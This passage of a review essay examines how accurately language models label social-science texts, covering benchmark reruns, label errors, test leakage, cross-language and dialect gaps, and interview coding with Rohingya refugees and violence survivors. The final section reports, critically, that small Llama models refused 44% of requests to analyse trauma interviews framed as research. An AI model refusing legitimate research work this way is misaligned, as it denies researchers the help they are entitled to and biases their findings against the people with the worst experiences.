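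Two other explanations are worth checking. The prompt may not convey what the psychologists meant, or the released labels may not match the texts. The supervised classifier's score of 71.6 is evidence against the second explanation, because a classifier can't learn to predict scrambled labels. But nobody seems to have read the disagreements. The error analysis published in 2023 covers figurative language, emotion, politeness and hate speech, and the 2026 analysis of empathy only counts which labels the models confused. Reading fifty of the disputed replies would probably show whether either explanation is right.

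For now, the empathy result is a good reason to be careful with this measure, but it gives little reason to distrust models across psychology.

### Emotion, faulty labels and leaked tests

On emotion, the best language model in 2026 scored 61.9, while the largest Flan model had scored 70.8 three years earlier. The second-smallest Flan model had scored 63.8, also higher than all 19 later models, although it did very poorly on most other tasks. On empathy, for example, it scored 16.7, which a program would get by always giving the same answer.

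The pattern recurs among the small decision models. One of them, decider-2b, scored 81.0 on emotion, 19 points above the best language model and 9 above the supervised classifier, but only 40.2 on figurative language, where the best language model scored 92.5. Ibrahim and Zaki don't explain this. It seems very unlikely that decider-2b is better than Opus 5 at interpreting emotion in general.

A more likely explanation begins with the gold labels. The emotion dataset consists of tweets with "weak" labels, which its creators assigned by an approximate method instead of having experts read each tweet. In the 50 tweets where Ziems and colleagues found so many wrong gold labels, they also judged 17 answers from the largest Flan model and 15 from ChatGPT to be defensible despite differing from the gold label. For example, the gold label for "i feel that the sweet team really accomplished that"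 is love and a model answered joy, but most people would accept either.

All the models had got these tweets "wrong", so they overstate how bad the whole dataset is. But with labels like these, a model can score higher by learning the dataset's labeling patterns, including its mistakes. A supervised classifier is trained to do this. Flan could have done it too, because its developers trained it on many existing language tasks, possibly including this dataset or a similar one. The decision models may also have seen similar data. If so, 70.8 overstates how well Flan would label emotions in a new collection, and 61.9 probably understates how well Opus 5 would.

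Ibrahim and Zaki say they cannot rule out test-data leakage, meaning that the models may have trained on the public benchmarks used to test them. All 18 tasks are older than the 2026 models.

Training data can raise a model's score even if the model has not memorised the answers. The misinformation task uses headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer. A model trained years later may have read the fact-checks or may know how the stories turned out, so it could do well on these headlines and worse on new ones. Similarly, a model that has read a news article before may remember which outlet published it, which is a strong hint about the article's ideology. Neither effect has been measured here, so the high score of 82.6 on news ideology could be partly due to recognition.

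Leakage could also distort comparisons between fields. A field whose researchers post their data online will have more of its benchmarks in the training text than one whose researchers work with confidential interviews. Models could score higher in the first field for that reason alone.

Ziems and colleagues suggest altering the test texts so that a memorised answer no longer helps. An easier option for researchers with unpublished texts is to have people label a few hundred and check whether the model is as accurate on them as on the benchmark. A large drop in accuracy would suggest leakage, although it could also mean that the new texts are harder.

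### Evidence from single fields

Studies that stay within one discipline can use its real codebooks and the texts its researchers care about. Political science has many such studies, including Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of models and human coders. Ibrahim and Zaki also cite two 2023 studies, one by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli and one by Törnberg, which reported that ChatGPT labelled political texts more accurately than crowd workers did. In psychology, they cite Rathje and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT models could recover psychological constructs from text.

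The two broad tests cover other disciplines much less. None of the 18 tasks in the rerun uses company reports, classroom transcripts or archival documents, so the results provide little direct evidence about management, education or history. The 2023 test included two event-extraction tasks meant partly for historians. On the simpler one, picking out the sentences in a story that describe a new event, the best zero-shot model scored 52.4 and the supervised classifier 75.8. The rerun dropped both tasks because their answers were not chosen from a fixed list, so there is no comparable 2026 figure.

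A researcher can learn more from accuracy on a similar task than from a discipline's average. For someone studying whether posts support a protest movement, the stance result is the closest guide, though a rough one, because the stance texts are all tweets about Donald Trump. None of the 18 tasks is similar to labeling how activists describe their own identity.

Scores from single-field studies aren't comparable across disciplines, partly because the human standard differs. Beating crowd workers is easier than matching a trained team. Tai and Li found a large gap between trained and untrained coders, so the same model could look excellent against untrained coders in one discipline and mediocre against a trained team in another.

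The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. In the 2023 results, the misinformation task scored higher than the emotion task on macro-F1 (77.4 versus 70.8) but lower on Cohen's kappa (0.55 versus 0.65). The misinformation task has two labels and the emotion task has six, so lucky guesses account for more of the misinformation task's macro-F1 score.

The effect is easy to calculate when a test contains equal numbers of each label, as most of these do. With $k$ labels and accuracy $a$,

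$$\kappa = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

In 2026, the best model for predicting toxicity was right 64.0% of the time, and the best for hate speech 59.8%. With two labels for toxicity and six for hate speech, the kappas are

$$\frac{0.640 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.28 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.598 - 0.167}{0.833} \approx 0.52.$$

The task with the lower accuracy has nearly twice the agreement beyond chance. Comparing accuracy from a sociology paper with kappa from a political-science paper could therefore mislead reviewers about which field has more reliable annotation.

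Real collections rarely contain equal numbers of each label, so accuracy on these tests may not carry over to them. Ibrahim and Zaki give full counts for Jev's empathy labels, which show how much accuracy can change. When strong and weak exploration are combined into one label, Jev identified 63 of the 332 replies that explored (19%) and 153 of the 166 that did not (92%), for an accuracy of 43%. On a forum where only one reply in ten explores, the same two rates would give an accuracy of about 85%, but Jev would still miss four out of five of the replies that explore.

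## Checking accuracy across languages, dialects and countries

All 18 tasks in the 2026 rerun were in English, so even the highest scores are weak evidence of how well a model would label a Swahili interview. Other researchers have compared accuracy across many languages, across countries that share a language, and across dialects within one country, and most found gaps. A group's low score can have several causes, and these need different remedies.

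Measured accuracy may be lower on one group's texts because the model has a weak command of the language and misreads ordinary sentences. Translation or a different model can help with this. The model may instead understand the sentences but lack cultural knowledge, such as which words are insults in a particular region. Local definitions and examples may supply that knowledge. The gold labels may also be less reliable for that group's texts, and if so, people have to redo them, because the other changes don't correct the labels.

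### The same labels in many languages

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* that GPT could accurately detect various psychological constructs in 12 languages, with simple prompts and no training examples. It also worked in several less widely spoken languages.

Later tests included more languages that are scarce online. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, more than half of which have few resources for training models. Annotators fluent in each language marked which of six emotions, if any, the writer or speaker seemed to feel. The researchers then prompted five open models, with eight labelled examples in each prompt.

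*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same texts and added four languages from the Horn of Africa. The competition had more than 700 participants. For most languages, teams could train their systems on labelled texts.

In *AfriHate*, a study of hate speech, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) assembled tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neither. The researchers prompted ten models, and GPT-4o did best.

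The table gives macro-F1 scores for 13 of the languages. The "same labels" column gives the scores of a program that assigns the same emotion labels to every text.

| Language | Emotion: same labels | Emotion: best prompted model | Emotion: best competition system | Hate speech: GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 24.6 | 79.7 | 92.6 | – |
| Latin American Spanish | 31.2 | 73.3 | 84.9 | – |
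| English | 36.7 | 65.6 | 82.3 | – |
| German | 44.9 | 59.2 | 74.0 | – |
| Hausa | 31.2 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 35.7 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 65.4 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 16.3 | 40.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Igbo | 23.6 | 37.4 | 60.0 | 80.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 21.8 | 34.4 | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| Swahili | 17.9 | 33.3 | 38.6 | 84.6 |
| Yoruba | 16.5 | 27.4 | 46.1 | 77.1 |
| Zulu | – | 22.0 | – | 71.4 |
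| Emakhuwa | 16.3 | 20.4 | 32.5 | – |

The emotion scores for prompted models range from 79.7 down to 20.4, partly because the datasets differ. The Hindi texts are sentences people made up to express emotion on a given topic, such as family, and most express only one emotion. The Yoruba texts come from the news. How often each emotion occurs also affects the scores. The best prompted model beat the program in the "same labels" column by 14 points in German and 15 in Swahili. F1 margins at different levels aren't strictly comparable, but the 26-point gap between the German and Swahili scores clearly overstates how much better the models are at German than at Swahili.

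### Telling the causes apart

Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language spoken by several million people in northern Mozambique, allow a much cleaner comparison because the Emakhuwa texts in *BRIGHTER* are verified translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones. The program that ignores the texts gets exactly the same score on both, as it should if the labels match.

Four of the five models scored about half as well on texts in Emakhuwa as on texts in Portuguese. Qwen2.5 fell from 40.4 to 20.4, DeepSeek-R1 from 39.6 to 19.1, Mixtral from 36.5 to 19.0 and Llama 3.3 from 34.1 to 19.0. The fifth, Dolly, scored about 16 in both languages, no better than a method that ignores the text. Some emotion may have been lost in the translation into Emakhuwa, but the obvious explanation for such a large drop is the models' weak command of the language. Training did not close the gap, as the competition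 winners scored 54.8 in Portuguese and 32.5 in Emakhuwa.

Weak command of the language does not explain the Swahili results well. GPT-4o scored 84.6 on a hate-speech test of 3,168 Swahili tweets, its highest score in any of the 15 African languages. On emotion, the winning team scored only 38.6, even with more than 3,300 labelled Swahili texts for training. The runner-up combined GPT-4o with other models and scored 38.5.

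If GPT-4o understands Swahili well enough to separate hateful tweets from merely abusive ones, it should be able to recognise joy. Its low emotion scores are more likely due to the texts or their gold labels. Three people labelled each Swahili text, compared with at least five for each English one, and an emotion counted as present only if at least two of them marked it. The researchers report acceptable reliability for every language, so the labels can't be close to random. Still, a researcher who saw only the emotion scores would wrongly conclude that models can't handle Swahili. A few Swahili speakers could probably identify the problem by reviewing the disputed texts.

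Hausa has the opposite pattern, with the highest emotion score and the lowest hate-speech score of the seven African languages that have both in the table. The gold labels seem reliable, since the annotators agreed well beyond chance (0.75 on a kappa-type measure) and a small supervised classifier trained on tweets in all 15 languages scored 82.2 on the Hausa ones. GPT-4o scored 56.9 without examples and 58.3 with 20. The same number of examples raised its score in Twi, a Ghanaian language, from 52.7 to 75.9.

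GPT-4o had particular trouble with the "hateful" label in Hausa, where its F1 was 41, compared with 71 for "abusive". This could be because it lacks cultural knowledge. The word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a reader has to know who is speaking and where. Because of words like this, the researchers' first keyword search for hateful Hausa tweets returned mostly harmless ones. It is unclear whether such words also caused GPT-4o's mistakes, because *AfriHate* contains no analysis of individual errors.

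None of these models is newer than early 2025. Today's models probably do better in Emakhuwa and Hausa, but they may also do better in Portuguese and English, so the gaps may remain. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of model. Without examples, GPT-4o averaged 63 across the 15 languages, while two of the best open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 37. With five examples, the open models averaged 57 and 55. These results matter to anyone with confidential interviews, who may have to run an open model on their own computers.

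### Labelling the original or a translation

A researcher with texts in another language can label them as they are or translate them first. Translation is appealing when the model works much better in English than in the language of the texts. Most of the models tested on Emakhuwa scored about twice as high on the Portuguese versions, which suggests that translation might raise scores considerably.

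That case favours translation, however, because the Portuguese texts being labelled were the originals, not translations. A researcher with interviews conducted in Emakhuwa would need a person to translate them. Programs label Emakhuwa badly because they were trained on so little of it, and they would probably translate it badly for the same reason.

In better-resourced languages, it may hardly matter whether texts are translated into English first. *Automated assessment of creativity in multilingual narratives* covers short stories in 11 languages that people had rated for originality. A model trained on English translations of the stories produced scores that correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 or higher, compared with 0.72 or higher for a model trained on the original texts. Both models had learned from human ratings, so a prompted model might behave differently. An original plot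 also probably survives translation better than an insult or a joke.

Translation can weaken the insult that makes a tweet hateful. *AfriHate* includes a Yoruba tweet about the APC, a Nigerian political party, that annotators labelled hateful. The tweet calls everyone in the party "oloriburuku", a harsh insult for a person with a bad destiny. The researchers' English translation uses "unfortunate", which sounds like pity, so a model given only the English could reasonably label the tweet neutral. The translation is still adequate for a researcher who wants to know only whether the tweet is about a political party.

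Researchers can also translate the measuring instrument instead of the texts. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Grievance Dictionary*, automatically translated a list of words for analysing violent or threatening texts and had people check the translations. The Dutch and German versions performed much like the English original, but some categories in the Italian version had low reliability. A codebook that works in English might also need testing in each new language.

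It may be better to give a language model its instructions in English, even when the text is in another language. The models in *BRIGHTER* generally did better this way than with translated instructions, and the difference was especially clear for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. One exception was Algerian Arabic, for which Qwen2.5 did better with instructions in standard Arabic.

A sensible starting point is therefore to keep the original text and write the instructions in English. The researcher can then label a few hundred texts both ways and compare the results with labels from native speakers. Those speakers should label the originals, because if they label translations, their gold labels will also miss any meaning lost in translation, and the model's labels will appear to match theirs.

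### One language in several countries

Comparing countries that share a language largely avoids the problem of weak command of that language. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label. The label was the same in all five countries for only 56% of the posts.

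The researchers then compared two OpenAI models with each country's labels, without telling the models which country they had in mind.

| Labels from | GPT-3.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.6 | 80.6 |
| United Kingdom | 72.5 | 79.7 |
| Australia | 72.4 | 78.0 |
| South Africa | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Singapore | 71.9 | 74.7 |

GPT-4 matched the labels from every country better than GPT-3.5 did, but the gap between countries grew. GPT-3.5 had matched the Singaporean labels slightly better than the American ones. GPT-4 then gained 10 points against the American labels and fewer than 3 against the Singaporean ones. Both models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a better model will be fairer.

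The gold labels could have caused some of this, because annotators in Singapore agreed with each other less than those in the United States did. To check, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore, so it was still wrong nearly three times as often for Singapore. The researchers recruited annotators through different companies in the two countries, which may have brought in different kinds of people, but missing cultural knowledge still seems the better explanation.

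Some posts require local knowledge. One sarcastic remark about married men going to church mentions the 2022 repeal of "377A", Singapore's law against sex between men. Most Singaporeans would recognise the reference, but most people in Ohio would not. When the researchers examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed, sarcasm was the most common reason.

Naming the country in the prompt did not help. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. They did not give it information about Singapore, which might have worked better than the name alone.

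*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, produced a ranking of countries that looks surprising at first. Three annotators labelled each of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The sample included 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and 20,000 for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and for Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector.

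| Country | Hateful tweets (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7 | 13.4 | 42.9 |
| United States | 0.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| Kenya | 0.2 | 1.5 | 9.1 |

The scores for the two systems are average precision, from 0 to 100. Each system ranks the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and its score is high if the truly hateful ones are near the top. Both systems scored about three times as high in India as in the United States, although WEIRD bias would be expected to favor the United States.

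Much of this comes from how common hate speech is in each country. If a system put the tweets in random order, its average precision would be about equal to the percentage that are hateful, so about 1.7 in India and 0.2 in Kenya. Llama's score was roughly six to ten times the random score in all four countries, so by that rough measure it did about equally well everywhere. Perspective scored at least 20 times the random score in every country, with the highest multiple in Kenya. The Kenyan result is very uncertain, however, because the annotators found only 31 hateful tweets there.

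Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the low number of hateful tweets makes the American score less reliable. Another possible explanation they give is that political hate was common in the American tweets but rare in the datasets used for training and testing. Across the 12 languages and countries, systems scored higher where the targets of hate in existing datasets were more like those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with the scores.

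The best systems also did not do best in English, even though researchers have built the most datasets for it. They scored 10.1 in English, slightly below their score in Indonesian. They averaged 23.1 for the five European languages and 9.3 for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

Local training data may still help. For Nigeria, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9, against 8.6 for Perspective. Some of that advantage may come from a shared definition of hate speech, since the annotation rules for *HateDay* drew on those used to label the classifier's training data.

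Both kinds of system did far worse on this random day of tweets than on existing academic datasets. Average precision across all models and places was 9.4 here, compared with 40 on the academic datasets. Those datasets contain a much higher share of hateful posts, which makes high scores easier to get. A researcher searching a whole country's tweets for something rare should expect results closer to the lower figure.

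### African American English

Accuracy can differ between dialects even within one city. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied emotion labels for African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They scored 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area, posted between 2010 and 2014, for features of the dialect. One such feature is the "be" in "They be the real troublemakers", which marks something habitual.

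People then labelled 875 of the tweets, about half of which had a high dialect score. For that half, the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. Outsiders can misread the dialect. For example, "You're a fool" may be friendly teasing.

GPT-4o-mini's overall scores were similar on the dialect-heavy tweets and the whole sample. Averaged across the emotions, its precision was 0.57 on the dialect-heavy tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, and its recall was 0.69 and 0.70. But its error rates for particular emotions differed greatly between dialect-heavy tweets and other tweets. When the annotators saw no anger, GPT-4o-mini was 2.8 times as likely to label a dialect-heavy tweet angry as another tweet. When they saw joy, it was four times as likely to miss the joy in a dialect-heavy tweet. SpanEmo, an older classifier popular with social scientists,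 wrongly labeled 60% of the dialect-heavy tweets and 25% of the other tweets angry.

The averages don't show this, partly because some errors were more common in the tweets with little or no dialect. GPT-4o-mini was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly label those tweets as joyful. A researcher who compared only average precision and recall would have concluded that the model performed equally well on both kinds of tweet, and then reported too much anger and too little joy among people who write in the dialect.

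The gold labels rely on few annotators. Two people labelled most of the dialect-heavy tweets, and only one person labelled about a quarter of them. The African American annotators also tended to mark more emotion than the others in both kinds of tweet. That could exaggerate the gap in missed joy, because they may have marked faint joy that other annotators would have ignored. It is a poor explanation for the false anger, because when annotators mark anger more readily, a model's anger label counts as a mistake on fewer tweets.

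Swearing may explain part of the gap. Two of the dialect features that Dorn and colleagues measured involve profanity. Emotion labels from the models and from annotators who don't speak the dialect followed those features more closely than the African American annotators' labels did. The models may therefore overreact to swearing in general, and the dialect-heavy tweets may contain more of it. Someone comparing groups of users would get the same false difference whether the models were reacting to swearing or to the dialect itself.

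Further training and prompt examples did little to help. Latimer is a version of GPT trained further on oral histories, folk tales and community publications from around the world. It was still 2.6 times as likely to falsely detect anger in the dialect-heavy tweets and 3.5 times as likely to miss joy. Adding examples to the prompt, with or without explanations, barely changed the overall scores. These were small, older models, and larger ones might respond better.

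Toxicity labels have the same problem as anger labels. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that popular toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African American English as offensive. A detector would make either mistake if it responded to certain words without accounting for how a community uses them.

### Indian English and the limits of recognising a dialect

Ibrahim and Zaki's 2026 rerun found the opposite of the dialect gap they expected. The test was to identify the grammatical feature in each of 266 examples of Indian English. GPT-4 scored 23.2 in 2023, and the best language model in 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 59.8. Jev, a cheap decision model that trailed the language models on nearly every other task, scored 64.0, although its lead over Gemini was within the margin of error.

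The prediction was about Jev's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ibrahim and Zaki measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into 15 bins by stated confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

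A model that assigned 90% confidence to every answer but was right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.30, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev's confidence to be least trustworthy on dialect, because its training data probably contained little of it. Jev's error on the Indian English task was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on the seven comparable tasks, which also use short texts. When Jev gave a confidence of at least 90% on the Indian English task, it was right 92% of the time.

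This is a counterexample to the idea that models always do worse on dialect, but it applies to Jev more than to the language models. Every other model in the main comparison had a calibration error of at least 0.181 on Indian English. That was much worse than usual for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, whose median errors across the main tasks were only 0.066 to 0.075. Ibrahim and Zaki's prediction would have been correct if they had made it about these three models.

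Jev's good result doesn't carry over to other tasks either. On empathy, its calibration error was 0.538, and it was highly confident about most replies even though its labels for them were little better than chance. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that one test on one dialect cannot establish fairness.

The task also tests only grammar. An Indian student who writes "I have a doubt about the fees" usually means that they have a question. A model could identify every grammatical feature in the student's messages and still label that sentence as distrust of the university.

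The African American English study comes closer to testing what matters, because its annotators judged what the writers felt. A similar test for Indian English would need ordinary messages, a construct such as trust or anger, and gold labels from people who use the dialect. The Indian tweets in *HateDay* partly provide such a test for hate speech, but the researchers selected them by the user's location, so they may contain anything from standard English to a mixture of English and Hindi.

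## Coding interviews with refugees and survivors of violence

Most texts in the language and dialect tests are tweets or single sentences. Interviews are harder to code because people give short answers, refer back to things they said earlier and don't explain what the interviewer already knows. Social scientists also rely on interviews to reach people who leave few written records, so the transcripts are likely to contain ways of speaking that are unfamiliar to a model.

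### The Rohingya interviews

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live in camps near Bangladeshi communities. Interviewers asked Rohingya and Bangladeshi parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Interviews averaged about 13 questions, and answers averaged 14 words.

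Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, marking each answer yes or no for every code. Some of the study's 19 codes draw finer distinctions than everyday speech. Wanting a daughter to become a doctor is an "ambition", because it is concrete, while wanting her to live with dignity is an "aspiration". Other codes cover parents' ability to act on their hopes, including their budget, their knowledge of the steps involved and their reliance on God.

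The researchers tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 13B, the base model and one tuned for chat. Each prompt covered one code and gave its definition and four labelled examples. Each example included a written explanation so that the model would reason before choosing a label. Most published studies give models much less help.

The alternative was iQual, a supervised method that members of the team had described a year earlier in *A Method to Scale-Up Interpretative Qualitative Analysis*. It trains a separate small classifier for each code. It first turns every answer into numbers, either by counting words and short phrases or with a small language model that gives similar sentences similar numbers. It then tries several standard classifiers, keeps the combination that best predicts the sociologists' codes on interviews left out of training, and labels the uncoded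 interviews.

On 200 coded interviews held back for testing, iQual had a mean F1 of 0.542 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT scored 0.414, the base Llama model 0.290 and its chat version 0.274. All four beat random guessing on every code. iQual got 3.1% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong and ChatGPT 9.1%. Adding ChatGPT's rewordings of coded answers to iQual's training set left its mean F1 almost unchanged at 0.541.

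All three language models assigned most codes too often, which is hard to avoid when a code is rare. If 30 of 1,000 answers express an idea and a model wrongly marks 5% of the other 970, it makes about 49 false marks, more than the 30 true cases.

The excess also varied by code. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about 3 times as often. Anyone relying on ChatGPT's labels would conclude that religion mattered much less in these parents' hopes than the sociologists' labels suggest.

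### Testing whose answers the models got wrong

To find out whether the errors depended on who was speaking, Ashwin and colleagues ran a regression for each code and each method. For interview $i$, let $y_i$ be the share of answers that the sociologists gave the code and $\hat{y}_i$ the share that the model gave it. The regression tries to predict the difference from 12 facts about the interview:

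$$y_i - \hat{y}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{refugee}_i + \beta_2\,\text{schooling}_i + \dots + \beta_{12}\,\text{trauma}_i + u_i.$$

The other facts include the eldest child's age and sex, the household's income and assets, and the round of the survey. If a model over-assigned a code equally to everyone, only $\beta_0$ would change. The other coefficients should be near zero unless the errors depend on the person or the survey round. (The paper does not state which way it subtracts, but this direction fits its results.)

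An F-test then checks whether the 12 coefficients are jointly larger than chance would produce. It uses $R^2$, the share of the variation in errors that the 12 facts explain. With 667 interviews,

$$F = \frac{R^2/12}{(1-R^2)/654}.$$

For low educational ambition, ChatGPT's $R^2$ was 0.0323, so $F$ was 1.82. If the errors were unrelated to all 12 facts, $F$ would usually be close to 1, and a value of 1.82 or more would occur about 4% of the time. For iQual, $F$ was 1.00.

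Other things being equal, ChatGPT's labels understated low educational ambition among refugees, relative to their hosts, by 1.6 percentage points (refugee coefficient 0.0157). This is about one answer in every five interviews.

Using ChatGPT's labels instead of the sociologists' codes changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than their hosts. In ChatGPT's labels, they did so slightly less often, and the difference was not significant. ChatGPT's labels also showed that parents whose eldest child was a boy were significantly more likely to have low ambitions for that child. The sociologists' codes showed no significant difference between boys and girls, and extending those codes to the full sample with iQual gave a weak estimate in the opposite direction.

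For each method, the table shows how many of the 19 codes had errors significantly related to the 12 facts taken together or to a particular fact. At the 5% significance level used here, chance alone would produce about one such code per cell.

| Method | All 12 facts together | Refugee status | Parent's schooling | Survey round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
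| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The difference between ChatGPT and iQual in the first column is too large to be due to chance. With a stricter threshold that accounts for running 19 tests, ChatGPT still fails on six codes and iQual on one. The refugee column is much closer, with ChatGPT failing on four codes and iQual on three. One of iQual's three is low educational ambition, where its errors were somewhat smaller than ChatGPT's and in the opposite direction.

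The comparison may also unfairly favor iQual. The regressions use 667 interviews, but the researchers held back only 200 for testing, so iQual was probably trained on most of the 667. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on answers it was trained on. The F1 scores don't have this problem, because they come from the held-back interviews.

The coding errors varied more consistently with parents' schooling than with refugee status. Compared with the sociologists, ChatGPT overused "no ambition", "low ability" and "low awareness" more for parents with less schooling, and overused high educational ambition and secular aspirations more for parents with more schooling. For "no ambition", the error differed by about six percentage points between parents ten years of schooling apart. A study of social class based on these labels would have exaggerated the gap between educated and uneducated parents. Where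 iQual's errors in coding awareness depended on schooling, they made the gap look smaller.

ChatGPT was not given anyone's level of schooling, so it must have been responding to something in the answers. It may have marked plain or short answers as showing a lack of ambition. Or less-educated parents may have given more borderline answers, which would lead to more false marks even if the model marked identical answers the same way.

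A significant F-test can reflect something other than bias against people. For "high ability", survey round was the only one of the 12 facts significantly related to ChatGPT's errors. The interviewers, the questions or the transcription may have changed between rounds.

### How much to blame on the population

Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly because their training text contained little about people like the Rohingya. That may be true, but the study has no comparison group from a well-represented population, since Bangladeshi villagers are not well represented either. If ChatGPT had coded interviews with parents in Manchester using the same 19 codes, it might have done almost as badly.

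Some of the prompts could have caused errors with any population. The sociologists counted concrete career goals as ambitions, but the prompt defined secular aspirations to include "achieving professional success." A model that coded a parent's wish for a son to become a doctor as a secular aspiration would have been following the prompt. This could account for part of the excess of secular aspiration codes.

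The prompts for secular and religious aspirations also instructed the model to withhold each label if an answer mentioned the other kind of aspiration, even though the sociologists' codes could overlap. A parent's hope that a son would memorise the Quran and be a kind man could get both codes from a sociologist but neither from a model that followed the prompts.

The examples in the prompts weren't much like the interviews either. To illustrate "high ability", meaning extraordinary efforts on a child's behalf, one prompt describes a parent who pays for a science summer camp every year, and another example mentions activities that will look good on a college application. Few parents in a refugee camp do such things. iQual learned from hundreds of interviews coded by the sociologists, so it had a much better chance of picking up rules they had never written down.

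Translation may have affected the two groups differently. Some interviews took place in Bengali and others in Rohingya, but all the transcripts were in Bengali. A program then translated them into English for the models. The interviews in Rohingya therefore went through two translations instead of one, which could produce unequal errors even if the model understood both groups equally well. Translation can't explain the whole gap between the methods, though, since iQual also used the English versions.

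The sociologists could also have made some of the errors. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined disagreements between a model and human coders in two other collections and traced most of them to people departing from their own written definitions. These departures explained 66% of the model's apparent false positives on Reddit posts and 96% on texts about sustainability. If the sociologists in Cox's Bazar had similar habits, iQual would have scored higher for learning them and ChatGPT lower for following the definitions.

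The models' age is another limitation. The journal version of the study lists Llama 3 among its keywords, but that model is also far behind current ones. In that version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) reach the same conclusion slightly more cautiously, writing that training a bespoke classifier "may be preferable" rather than "probably preferable", as in the 2023 paper. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Rohingya interviews on a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether the schooling and refugee effects remain.

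### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

The models in the Rohingya study assigned codes too freely, whereas those in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) often refused to process the interviews.

The interviewees were 21 Black men whom a trauma centre near Washington, DC, had admitted with violent injuries between 2013 and 2015. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the shooting or fight, earlier trauma, retaliation and sexual behaviour. Three Black women coded the interviews inductively, proposing codes from their reading instead of applying a fixed list. They began with 41 codes and merged them into 11, including "masculinity" and "perceived community violence".

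To keep the interviews confidential, the researchers ran two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on university computers. In most of their 118 experiments, they split the transcripts into pieces of at most 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, and asked the model to list the themes in each. They then grouped the results from four experiments into a shorter list of codes.

On average, the models refused 44% of requests. For some of the men, up to 65% of what they had described was left out. The most common stated reason was that the account of violence was too graphic, although the prompts presented the task as research on survivors. Sexual activity and race, both central to the original study, also led to refusals.

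Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the 11 human codes that a model's output matched, and the share of the model's codes that matched any human code. Neither quality score was related to the refusal rate, so researchers could not use the scores to detect refusals. A theme such as masculinity probably comes up so often that a model can find it in the passages it doesn't refuse. But if a researcher wanted to count how many men described a particular trauma, the refused passages would make the count too low, probably most of all for the men with the worst experiences.

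### Separating refusals, dialect and pipeline design

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models were biased against African American English and the survivors' experiences. The study documents the refusals well, but it can't show how much of the problem came from dialect.

The study's best evidence on dialect is that explicit language, especially the n-word, "almost guaranteed refusal" even when the speaker was not insulting anyone. The worst run of the 1B model also focused excessively on the men's use of words such as "get" and "like", and none of its final codes matched a human one. These look like failures to handle the dialect, but every participant was a Black man from the same area, and nearly all of them had violent events to describe. An interview with a white survivor who told the same story in standard English might have triggered just as many refusals.

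Researchers could better separate the effects of dialect and violence on refusal rates by rewriting some passages in standard English while keeping the violence, and removing the violence from others while keeping the dialect.

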